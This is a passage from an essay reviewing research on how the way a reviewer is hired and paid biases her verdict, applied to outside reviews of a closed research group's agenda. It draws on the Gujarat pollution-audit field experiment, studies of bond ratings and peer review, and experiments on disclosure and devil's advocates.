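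The private valuations are good evidence against the rival explanation that agents knew the fair value and shaded it to please their clients, because no client would see the private figure and shading it could only lose the agent money. Agents were also poor judges of their own accuracy. In the third experiment, 57 per cent of agents bet that their valuation lay within $1.5 million of the professors', and only 25 per cent were right.

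Agents in the second experiment recognized some of their bias but underestimated its size, so "unconscious" is an overstatement. Asked how far their role had biased them, on a scale from 0 to 10, they gave an average of 4.6. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuation by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by about $0.1 million. Together these account for $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million. The experiments show that people didn't correct the bias for a bonus of $3, or $6 if they bet and won, but not that they were unable to. With more at stake or more time, some might have started again from the documents.

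If the claim is even partly right, it weakens DeAngelo's case for relying on a reviewer's reputation with her other clients. A reviewer who believes her own softened verdict doesn't think she has anything to hide, so she doesn't fear losing those clients over it. Moore and colleagues make the same point about criminal penalties for accounting fraud. Accounting scholars have often assumed instead that auditors weigh their incentives, as Nelson (2010) does in *A Review of Experimental and Archival Conflicts-of-Interest Research in Auditing*.

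In these experiments, the agents' confidential figures leaned the same way as their public ones. A funder may therefore not get a less biased opinion by asking the group's reviewer for a separate letter that the group will never see. Such a letter would help if the reviewer were hiding her real opinion from the group.

### Changing who hires the auditor

A more direct remedy is to take the hiring away from the party under review. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) used experimental markets where they could observe each violation of auditor independence. Managers could hire and fire the auditor in some markets, and investors could in others. Giving investors this power significantly reduced the proportion of violations, and further analysis suggested that fewer violations raised the total gains from trade.

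DeAngelo's reasoning predicts this result, because investors, unlike managers, lose money when an auditor approves bad accounts. A research funder is in a similar position to investors if it wants to know whether the agenda is sound. A funder that has publicly praised the agenda may be less eager to hear bad news.

Formally changing who appoints the reviewer may also leave the old influence in place. *The Impact of the Auditor Selection Process and Audit Committee Appointment Power* (2018) raises this worry about rules that force companies to change their auditor or put the job out to tender, which may achieve little if managers still have a large say in the appointment. A closed research group would keep such a say if the funder made the final choice from a list the group had drawn up. The Gujarat experiment, described in the next section, tested the transfer of hiring power on working auditors.

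### Telling the reader about the conflict

Disclosure is a simpler remedy that leaves the reviewer and her fee as they are and warns the reader. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in full. The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Others acted as advisers, who could examine each jar closely before writing down a suggested value for a guesser.

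In one condition, the researchers paid advisers more when the guess was accurate. In the other two, they paid advisers more when the guess was too high, but the guesser received a note disclosing this in only one of them. The researchers also paid all the advisers for accurate private estimates, so they could see how far the advice differed from what an adviser believed.

A follow-up with 261 people replaced the jars with four houses in Pittsburgh whose sale prices the researchers knew. In the jar experiment, people tended to guess too low, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. The follow-up fixed this weakness. Each adviser also kept the same partner for all four houses and had to write out the disclosure by hand. The table gives the main averages from both experiments.

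| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin jars: advice above adviser's own estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Coin jars: guesser's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Houses: advice above adviser's own estimate | $1,142 | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Houses: guesser's pay per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

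Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration of the jars' values, an increase of about 0.7 standard deviations, and raised their exaggeration of the houses' values by about 0.5 standard deviations. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they made larger errors in the first experiment and earned less money in the second.

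Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect readers to discount it, or they may feel freer to mislead readers who they feel have had fair warning. Their later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), examined both mechanisms. Readers also find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. Cain and Moore gave 112 students a suggested answer to questions such as the population of the United States, set 50 per cent too high or too low. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up or down. The suggestions strongly shifted the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

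Unlike the agents studied by Moore and colleagues, these advisers hardly changed their private estimates in response to their incentives. For the houses, their average private estimates all fell between $200,000 and $204,000, while their advice rose from about $204,000 to $255,000. They knew roughly what the houses were worth and advised something else. So the same kind of conflict can lead people to exaggerate deliberately in one setting and to shift their sincere opinions in another. This may be because the house advisers had tax valuations and the prices of comparable homes to keep their private estimates steady, whereas the agents had to value a company with much less to go on. A private letter to the funder might recover the honest opinion of a reviewer like the house advisers, but it would do little with one like the agents, whose private opinion would already have shifted.

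Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain, who is a party to the dispute, and Banker describe three of them in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020). Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and readers got feedback. Church and Kuang found the same when readers could punish bad advice, as did Sah when advisers had a professional norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying too easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt's advisers, for example, knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so any advice outside it was plainly a lie. Church and Kuang acknowledged that in ordinary life it can be hard to tell a biased adviser from an unlucky one.

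The objection is strong for reviews of research agendas, where nobody can say at what point calling an agenda "promising" becomes a lie. But disclosure can backfire even with coin jars. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a version in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

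These findings don't justify hiding conflicts of interest. Cain warns against generalising from his two experiments, and expects disclosure to help readers who know how much to discount conflicted advice, such as institutional investors and experienced lawyers. A funder who reads many reviews is more like these readers than like a student guessing the value of coins. But institutional investors learn how much to discount by seeing how analysts' recommended stocks perform, and research funders rarely get such feedback.

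### Appointing a friend as the critic

A group that worries about hearing only agreement may ask a friend to argue the other side. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, tested whether this "devil's advocate" works as well as someone who actually disagrees. She describes one experiment in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Each participant joined what seemed to be a group discussion about how much compensation to award in a legal case, but the researchers had written all the other members' arguments in advance. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. In some versions, another member argued for a high award, either because that was his opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate.

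The dissenter said the same words in both conditions. Afterwards, each participant listed her thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and separated her own ideas from paraphrases of what others had said. This measures how participants thought, not whether they reached better decisions. The devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt people to find more support for the opinion they already had.

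Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, extended the comparison by measuring the number and quality of solutions people came up with when they faced a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one who agreed with the position he argued, one who disagreed with it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the advocates. Even the advocate who believed what he was saying did worse, though he differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been assigned the role. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

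Assigned critics can be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complicated planning task using one of two formal methods of dissent. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups using "dialectic inquiry", which sets a rival plan against the original. The experiment had no sincere dissenter, so it doesn't contradict Nemeth's findings.

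For a closed group, appointing a friend as critic has further drawbacks that Nemeth deliberately excluded from her design. She gave both critics the same script, but a real critic has to find her own arguments. In Che and Kartik's model, a dissenter searches hard for them because she wants to persuade, and a friend who thinks the agenda is sound lacks that motive. Calvert saw value in a friendly adviser's warning, but the friend's objections lose that value because the group asked her to object.

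The friend can still find a broken step in a proof, but she is least useful on whether the agenda addresses the right problem, because that criticism only works if the group takes her argument seriously. The exercise might do harm if members come away with better answers to objections that nobody pressed very hard. A group with no sincere critic inside it would do better to look for one outside, even at some risk to its secrets.

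### What short experiments leave out

None of these reviewers had much to lose. Moore's agents could each gain at most $10 in future business, and the house advisers worked with their partners for four rounds. A researcher who has relied on a group's unpublished data for five years, and whose friends work there, faces a different kind of pressure. She also has longer to build a reputation, so a long relationship doesn't necessarily make every reviewer more lenient. These experiments don't measure whether the pressure or the concern for reputation has the larger effect.

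Most of the tasks also had a known answer. The researchers knew what was in the jars and what the houses had sold for, and a panel of professors had estimated even the value of the company in Moore's study. Murrie and colleagues found more drift on the instrument that left more to judgement, which suggests an open question about a research agenda would produce more still. But the German participants judged a case with no right answer, and their verdicts shifted less than their choice of evidence.

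They also spent only about half an hour on it. A reviewer who spends weeks on a research agenda has time to correct her first impression or become attached to it.

Finally, almost all of these researchers measured bias as a number, such as a risk score or a price, but a reviewer of an agenda mostly writes prose. She can soften her report by leaving out her most damaging objection, or by putting it on the last page as a question. Otzipka and Volbert came closest to measuring this when they recorded which facts their participants considered most important. The credibility ratings alone showed no significant sign of who had hired the expert.

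## The Gujarat audit experiment and other changes in who pays

The participants in the laboratory experiments had little to lose by being candid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment with auditors whose income came from the factories they audited. The researchers ran it for two years in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and worked with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, to change the terms on which the auditors worked.

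### How plants bought their audits

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator.

The court knew that this arrangement created a conflict of interest and added safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed an inaccurate report could lose certification, and the regulator could void that auditor's reports on other plants. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

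Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Some said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, roughly $200, and plants outside the reform reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings for what they charged. Manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the scheme because the regulator never used the reports. According to Pande (2016), a teaching case on the episode, the court refused in 2010 and ordered the regulator to use the data.

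The safeguards left the auditors' main incentive in place. The three-year limit ended an auditor's work for one plant, but the auditor then had to find another, and a reputation for leniency helped. The penalties worked only if someone noticed a false report, and almost nobody checked the reports.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, the researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors.

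Under the reform, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random from the certified firms that had volunteered, and the plant had to accept the auditor it was assigned. They paid the auditor from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same points. The colleges' certification covered a different class of plant, so they could not win future audits from the plants they checked.

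The fourth part, pay for accuracy, began only in the second year. The researchers ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the back-checks and paid the most accurate half 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

The researchers also needed accurate pollution readings from the ordinary plants, so the same colleges tested a sample of them in the last audit season. The auditors there had no warning, and the results affected nobody's pay. About six months after the final audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 of the 473 plants.

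### What the second measurements showed

Ordinary auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for dust in their boiler smoke, and 73 per cent of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the back-checks, only 19 per cent of readings fell in that range and 59 per cent were above the limit. Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of back-check readings met the standard, compared with about 85 per cent of the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues therefore estimate that 29 per cent of ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance.

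Readings bunched just under the limit suggest that auditors made up numbers that would not attract attention. A sincere but lenient auditor would probably have produced readings that were somewhat too low at every level of pollution. Some very clean plants also seem to have been given readings just under the limit, perhaps because writing down a plausible figure was cheaper than taking a measurement.

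Auditors in the reformed system were about 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely, a fall of 23 percentage points. In plants outside the reform, auditors understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the reform removed about 70 per cent of that error. Some misreporting remained under the reform, where 39 per cent of auditors' dust readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks.

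Plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Accurate reports put these plants at the most risk, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for extreme violations. The estimate depends partly on several very dirty plants in the ordinary group, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, since the plants had records of violations and their other samples were also high.

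The audits went to a regulator that could punish the plant, and that was enough to change what the worst polluters did, even though the reform didn't require anyone to publish the audits. This supports the earlier argument that a confidential review can be effective if someone other than the reviewed party reads it and can act on it.

### The same auditor on different terms

The reform might have attracted more honest audit firms rather than making firms more honest. Duflo and colleagues could test this because some firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). The table compares the reform's effect across all firms with its effect within the same firm.

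| Effect of the reform on auditors' reports | All firms | Same firm under both systems |
|---|---|---|
| Readings reported as within the legal limit | 15 percentage points fewer | 18 percentage points fewer |
| Reported pollution, in standard deviations | 0.10 higher | 0.13 higher |
| Reported pollution minus back-check, in standard deviations | 0.21 higher | 0.15 higher |

The same audit firm reported more pollution at plants that the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. The firm's honesty, total income and awareness of being studied were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. Much of the false reporting therefore came from the terms on which the auditors worked, and a regulator would not have changed those terms by choosing auditors of good character.

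The comparison is weaker on the last measure, the only one that allows for changes in the plants' actual pollution. On that measure, the same-firm estimate is close to the estimate for all firms but is not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The other two measures probably understate the effect, because plants in the reformed system were becoming cleaner, which would have lowered honest readings. A firm could employ several teams, so it may have sent its most careful people to the plants where it expected back-checks. That would still be a response to the terms, but it would not show that the same individuals had changed.

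### Which part of the reform mattered

Every plant in the reformed system got random assignment, flat pay, back-checks and accuracy pay together, so the experiment can't show what each would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test them separately, and they doubted that some would work on their own. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can keep a higher fee or share it with the plant. Back-checks are a weak deterrent if plants still choose their auditors, because lenient auditors get more work. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples.

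Accuracy pay started partway through the experiment, which gives some evidence of its effect. At the beginning, auditors in the reformed system reported 0.22 standard deviations more pollution than ordinary auditors did. In Duflo and colleagues' fitted trend, that gap closed over the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay started. They attribute the closing gap to plants cutting their emissions. Some auditors may also have become lenient again after finding that inaccuracy had no stated penalty.

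Taken at face value, the jump is larger than the total improvement in accuracy that the back-checks measured at the end of the second year, which would make paying auditors for accuracy the most important part of the reform. But the estimate is imprecise, and it is valid only if nothing else changed for the reformed plants at the same time.

Back-checks may also have had a separate effect, though the evidence is tentative. In the last season, firms that had recently undergone a back-check reported more accurately at ordinary plants, where they had no official reason to expect one. They may have concluded that any of their reports could be checked.

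### Applying the reform to a research agenda

Back-checks and accuracy pay need something that a second person can measure. An audit team with the maximum 15 plants, measuring about seven pollutants on three visits, produced about 315 readings a year, so back-checks on a fifth of them would cover 63. A reviewer of research agendas produces much less to check. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that experts' scores vary with both leniency and noise, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that one reviewer's scores are on average a point too high. If a funder compared each of her reviews with one by a new expert drawn at random, it would need about twelve comparisons before the average gap was twice its standard error, and she may never write that many reviews.

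A funder could still back-check the parts of a review that have definite answers, such as whether a proof holds or an experiment gives the reported result. For the reviewer's judgement of whether an agenda addresses the right problem, the funder would have to rely on random assignment and flat pay. These stop the group from choosing the reviewer or controlling her fee, but the Gujarat experiment doesn't show that they work without back-checks.

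Unlike many reviewers, the Gujarat auditors also probably knew their numbers were false. Moore's agents, who privately believed their slanted valuations, kept most of their bias even when offered a bonus for accuracy. A sincere reviewer whose opinion has drifted may respond less to accuracy pay than an auditor who makes up a reading. Assigning her at random might prevent some of the drift, because she would never have a client.

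Random assignment also requires the power to enforce it. A plant had to admit whichever auditor the researchers drew, but a closed research group can refuse. Even under threat of closure, about 30 per cent of plants submitted no audit in a given year. Some had shut down or disputed that the rules covered them, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants stayed out of the ordinary system. A funder could make a grant conditional on accepting a reviewer from a list that the group did not draw up, but a group with other sources of money could decline both the grant and the reviewer.

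Drawing a new reviewer every year would waste much of the effort reviewers put into learning a difficult agenda. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to learn a client's business. A longer assignment need not create access dependence if the reviewed group has no say in ending or renewing it.

### Whether the reform lasted

The board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks by academic experts in 2012, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), a nonprofit that helped fund the experiment. Because the audit scheme came from a court order, the changes needed the High Court's approval, which took until 2015. The board then introduced random assignment and fixed fees but not the on-site back-checks. 3ie had said in a summary that auditors'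 work would be double-checked, but in 2019 officials were still only reading through the reports.

No official gave 3ie a reason for leaving out the back-checks. 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have had some influence. If the auditors did influence the decision, they helped to keep out checks that would expose them.

*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports that software has assigned auditors at random across the state since March 2015, so neither auditors nor officials decide who audits a plant. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price, so they can't use the money to reward a favourable report. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie reports a new comparison of audit readings with independent measurements, so it is unclear whether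 the permanent system matches the 80 per cent reduction, which auditors achieved with back-checks and, by the end, pay for accuracy.

Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of the Gujarat scheme, but by 2019 neither had changed its rules, and plants there certified their own compliance. In August 2025 the national government issued rules for environmental audits across India. The rules assign auditors to projects at random and bar anyone with personal, financial or professional ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The National Productivity Council, a government body, will certify the auditors and monitor their performance, according to Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit*.

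Critics doubt that this is enough. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis on the Indian law blog Law and Other Things, argues that the rules do not correct the "underlying incentive distortion" and suggests that regulators review a random subset of audits. Gujarat had approved similar back-checks but not carried them out. Hindustan Times' *Indian govt amends environmental guidelines to slash industrial red tape* attributes to environmentalists in general the worry that relying on private auditors could give industry free rein.

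### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating resembles a verdict on a research agenda more than a pollution reading does, because it is an opinion about the future. Who pays for ratings has also changed. Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974.

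Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in the bond market can't explain this, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings.

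The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest in 1974, or $222,000 in 2010 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had just loosened its standards that year, ratings on other bonds should have risen too.

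The comparison shows that ratings rose when issuers started paying, but it doesn't show whether the earlier or later ratings were more accurate. S&P may have been too strict when investors paid, since investors have reason to value caution. The evidence also comes from one change at one agency, which chose when to make it.

Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, checked the accuracy of ratings against later defaults. Companies that had dealt with a rating agency for longer received better ratings than their observable characteristics predicted, but they were no less likely to default. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest. Companies were not randomly assigned to long relationships, so agencies may have become more generous over time, or companies may have stayed with agencies that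 were generous from the start. A closed research group could end up with favourable reviewers in either of these ways.

Duflo and colleagues cite two further comparisons. Strobl and Xia looked at companies rated by both an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. Different methods could explain a gap between the two agencies' ratings, but they don't obviously explain why the gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency that both assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of loans and bonds. The internal monitoring team judged them more accurately than the team closer to the agency's business, and the difference between the teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. The monitoring team's work was much like a back-check, though the team may also have had better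 information.

*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* compares issuer-paid and investor-paid rating agencies from 1997 to 2007. It cites several papers which found that who pays affects the average rating, although an agency's concern for its reputation might be expected to prevent such bias.

Charging investors for ratings creates a different conflict. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards the financial positions of their investor clients. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to scrutinise the rating. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, but it is a reason to distinguish payment by the reader from payment out of a neutral pool. In Gujarat, the experiment's researchers raised the money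 for the pool themselves, and an auditor's fee did not depend on whether a plant passed.

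## Statistical records from journals, audit firms, boards and analysts

Researchers can rarely assign reviewers at random, as they did in Gujarat, so they mostly rely on records that journals, grant agencies and companies kept for their own purposes. These records cover tens of thousands of reviews by people with careers at stake. But somebody chose each reviewer for a reason, and that reason may also explain the verdict.

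### Reviewers suggested by authors

Many scientific journals invite authors to name people who could review their paper. Of the 119 journals covered by *Peer review practices by medical imaging journals*, 48 gave authors that option and 23 required them to use it. Editors have reason to welcome the names because they are finding it harder to recruit qualified reviewers (Schwartz, Markel and colleagues, 2026, *Ten simple rules for suggesting reviewers during a paper submission*). But the editor still decides whom to invite, so an author-suggested reviewer is only a mild case of a hand-picked one.

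In *Differences in review quality and recommendations for publication between peer reviewers* (2006), Schroter, Tite and colleagues compared reviewers suggested by authors with reviewers chosen by editors at ten biomedical journals. Editors chose reviewers as usual. If an editor had picked nobody from the author's list, an administrator invited people from it in order until one agreed. The researchers collected 788 reviews of 329 papers, and each paper had at least one reviewer of each kind.

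Two trained raters scored each review from 1 to 5 on a standard questionnaire, without knowing who had written it or who had suggested the reviewer. The questions include whether the reviewer discussed the paper's originality, identified weaknesses in its methods and gave evidence for the comments. Reviewers suggested by authors averaged 2.58 and those chosen by editors 2.64, a difference that could easily be chance. But only 13 per cent of the author-suggested reviewers advised rejection, compared with 24 per cent of the editors' reviewers.

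Other studies have also found that reviewers suggested by authors write reports of equal quality but give more favourable advice. *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?* (Wager, Parkin and Tamber, 2006) examined 100 papers submitted to medical journals, each with one reviewer suggested by the authors and one chosen by the editors. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* (Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues, 2015) rated 800 reports from three journals. The largest and most recent analysis, summarised in the physics publisher AIP Publishing's *Integrity in Peer Review*, covered more than 35,000 submissions to 37 of its own journals between January 2024 and June 2025, but did not score the quality of the reviews.

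| | Authors' reviewers advising acceptance | Other reviewers advising acceptance | Authors' reviewers advising rejection | Other reviewers advising rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | 57% | 46% | 13% | 24% |
| Wager and colleagues, first reports | 47% | 35% | 10% | 23% |
| Wager and colleagues, after the authors replied | 65% | 66% | 10% | 14% |
| AIP Publishing, reviewers of the same paper | not given | not given | 12% | 18% |

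The equal quality scores are only partly reassuring. The questionnaire gives a reviewer credit for discussing the methods, but the raters did not check whether she had found the paper's worst flaw. A reviewer who raised four minor problems and kept quiet about a fatal one could score as well as a reviewer who raised all five. The scores do show that the reviewers chosen by authors were not lazy or incompetent and that their comments were about as informative as anyone else's, but a reader who relied on their verdicts could be misled.

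The third row of the table is harder to interpret. After the authors answered the first round of comments, the reviewers suggested by editors were almost as favourable as those suggested by authors. Perhaps the authors' reviewers had recognised from the start that the problems were fixable, or perhaps the tougher reviewers had forced the authors to fix them. In the second case, the paper needed the tougher reviewers, but a funder who saw only the final reports would conclude that it made no difference who had suggested the reviewer.

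### How large the leniency is

In 2011 and 2012, the neuroscience section of PLOS ONE required authors to suggest reviewers. Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably*, obtained its records for 7,965 papers. The journal accepted 67 per cent of papers when the editor had found all the reviewers, 79 per cent when the author had suggested some of them and 89 per cent when the author had suggested all of them. At AIP Publishing, the rates were 61, 78 and 89 per cent.

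These gaps exaggerate the effect of who chooses the reviewers, because the different kinds of panel read different papers. An editor may choose to rely on the author's list when a paper looks sound, or may have to when its field is tiny. Comparing reviewers of the same paper removes this problem. On a scale of rejection, major revision, minor revision and acceptance, reviewers suggested by authors scored papers 0.36 of a step higher overall than reviewers chosen by editors, but only 0.22 of a step higher when both reviewed the same paper.

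That smaller gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the earlier model, where an agenda deserved a 4 and needed a 5, a gap that size would raise one reviewer's chance of passing the agenda from 24 to about 32 per cent. A group that could spot the most lenient of five candidates would raise it to 55 per cent, so authors seem to be much worse than that at getting lenient reviewers.

One reason may be that authors seldom learn which reviewers are friendly. Most journals keep reviewers anonymous, so an author who suggests three names might see only two unsigned reports. *How many submissions are needed to discover friendly suggested reviewers?* simulates an author in this position and finds that it would take hundreds of submissions to identify even a few friendly reviewers. A closed research group, by contrast, knows who wrote each report and usually talks to the reviewer as well,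 so it may need only one round to identify them.

The same paper lists evidence against a general effect. In some earlier research, the difference between reviewers of the same submission was not significant, and in some fields there was none. But the null results mostly come from small samples, and a study of a hundred papers could easily miss a gap the size of the one in PLOS ONE, a quarter of a standard deviation.

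Grant applications are closer to research agendas, because the reviewer has to judge work that nobody has done yet. *Gender and other potential biases in peer review* (Severin, Martins and colleagues, 2020) analysed 38,250 reviews of applications to the Swiss National Science Foundation, which funds research in all disciplines. On a scale of 1 to 6, reviewers nominated by the applicant gave scores about half a point higher than reviewers the foundation had found, or about 0.4 standard deviations. This difference was adjusted for the field, the applicant's age and institution, and the reviewer's country.

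The foundation's staff had already excluded nominees with conflicts of interest, meaning anyone who had published with the applicant in the past five years, worked at the same institution or was competing in the same funding round. The half-point gap remained after this screening, so a rule against inviting collaborators and colleagues would not remove it. Severin and colleagues, who worked for or with the foundation, add that some of the gap may reflect expertise, since applicants know who understands their field. They did not test whether expertise or bias was the right explanation. The foundation thought bias was more likely and stopped taking nominations in 2016.

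In the Swiss data, reviewers based outside Switzerland gave scores about half a point higher than Swiss reviewers did, a difference almost as large as the previous one. Swiss reviewers may have known more about the applicants, or they may have given lower scores to rivals for the same funding. A funder that chose a group's competitors as reviewers instead of its friends could therefore replace one bias with another of similar size.

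### What readers do with a kind verdict

Editors did not seem to treat praise from authors' reviewers with more suspicion, though discounting it would have limited the harm from those reviewers' leniency. Schroter and colleagues looked at 106 papers on which authors' and editors' reviewers disagreed. The final decision matched the preference of the authors' reviewers in 54 cases and that of the editors' reviewers in 52. Editors accepted 30 of the 75 papers that the authors' reviewers liked better, and 7 of the 31 that their own reviewers liked better.

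Editors at two of the three journals studied by Kowalczuk and colleagues gave more weight to who had suggested each reviewer. At those journals, the advice of the reviewer suggested by the author predicted the final decision less well than the other reviewer's advice did. Only six papers were accepted when the author's reviewer recommended acceptance and the other recommended rejection. At the third journal, neither reviewer's advice was a significantly better predictor. The editors knew who had suggested each reviewer and had a second report on the same paper. A closed group has no editor, and a funder reading its reviews may have neither advantage.

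Making reviewers sign their reports is sometimes proposed as a safeguard, but the evidence for it is poor. Schroter and colleagues found that the leniency of author-suggested reviewers was greater at the BMJ, where authors knew who had reviewed them, than at journals with anonymous review. They warned that other differences between the journals might explain this. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared two similar journals, one with signed and one with anonymous reviews, and found no such difference. Publishing the exchange does not seem to remove the leniency either. Bornmann and Daniel (2010), in *Do Author-Suggested Reviewers Rate Submissions More Favorably than Editor-Suggested Reviewers?*, studied an atmospheric chemistry journal that reviews papers in public and, according to Acuna and colleagues, found author-suggested reviewers 30 to 42 per cent more favourable.

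These results suggest that signing and publishing reviews have little effect on sincere leniency, since a reviewer who believes her own verdict has nothing to hide. Signing might still restrain a reviewer who knows she is overpraising, but it also lets the author know whom to blame for a harsh review.

### Authors and chief executives who pick their own reviewers

*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a leading journal published by the American academy of distinguished scientists, let academy members choose all the reviewers for their own papers. A member collected at least two reviews and submitted them with the paper for the editorial board to approve. PNAS also had an ordinary route, in which an editor finds anonymous reviewers.

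Rand and Pfeiffer (2009), in *Systematic Differences in Impact across Publication Tracks at PNAS*, counted citations to 2,695 papers published in 2004 and 2005. After adjustment for subject, date and free online access, contributed papers received about 10 per cent fewer citations than ordinary submissions. The least-cited tenth of contributed papers received about 30 per cent fewer citations than the least-cited tenth of ordinary submissions, but the most-cited tenth of contributed papers received about 10 per cent more than the most-cited tenth of ordinary submissions.

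The pattern among the most-cited papers is the best argument in these records for letting researchers choose their reviewers. Ordinary referees may turn down unusual work that later proves important, and a member who can find two sympathetic readers can publish it anyway. But academy members are eminent, and some of their best papers might have been highly cited by any route. Citations also measure attention rather than soundness. Members chose which papers to send by this route, so they may have used it for their weakest work, their boldest work, or both. Rand and Pfeiffer could not separate these possibilities.

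The Scholarly Kitchen (2016) reported that most members rarely used the privilege, while a small group used it very often. A few people can therefore do most of the damage from such a privilege. Davis, a publishing consultant, analysed 55,889 PNAS papers from 1997 to 2014 and found that the citation gap shrank from about 14 per cent in 2005 to about 2 per cent in 2014. He suggested that the gap shrank because the journal had tightened its limits on members over those years. The timing is consistent with his explanation, but other things also changed in the same period.

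A company's board of directors is supposed to monitor the chief executive and dismiss one who performs badly, but the chief executive often has a say in who joins it. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured the share of directors on each American board who had joined after the chief executive took office. Where this share was higher, the chief executive's job depended less on the company's performance, and the pay was higher but not more closely tied to results.

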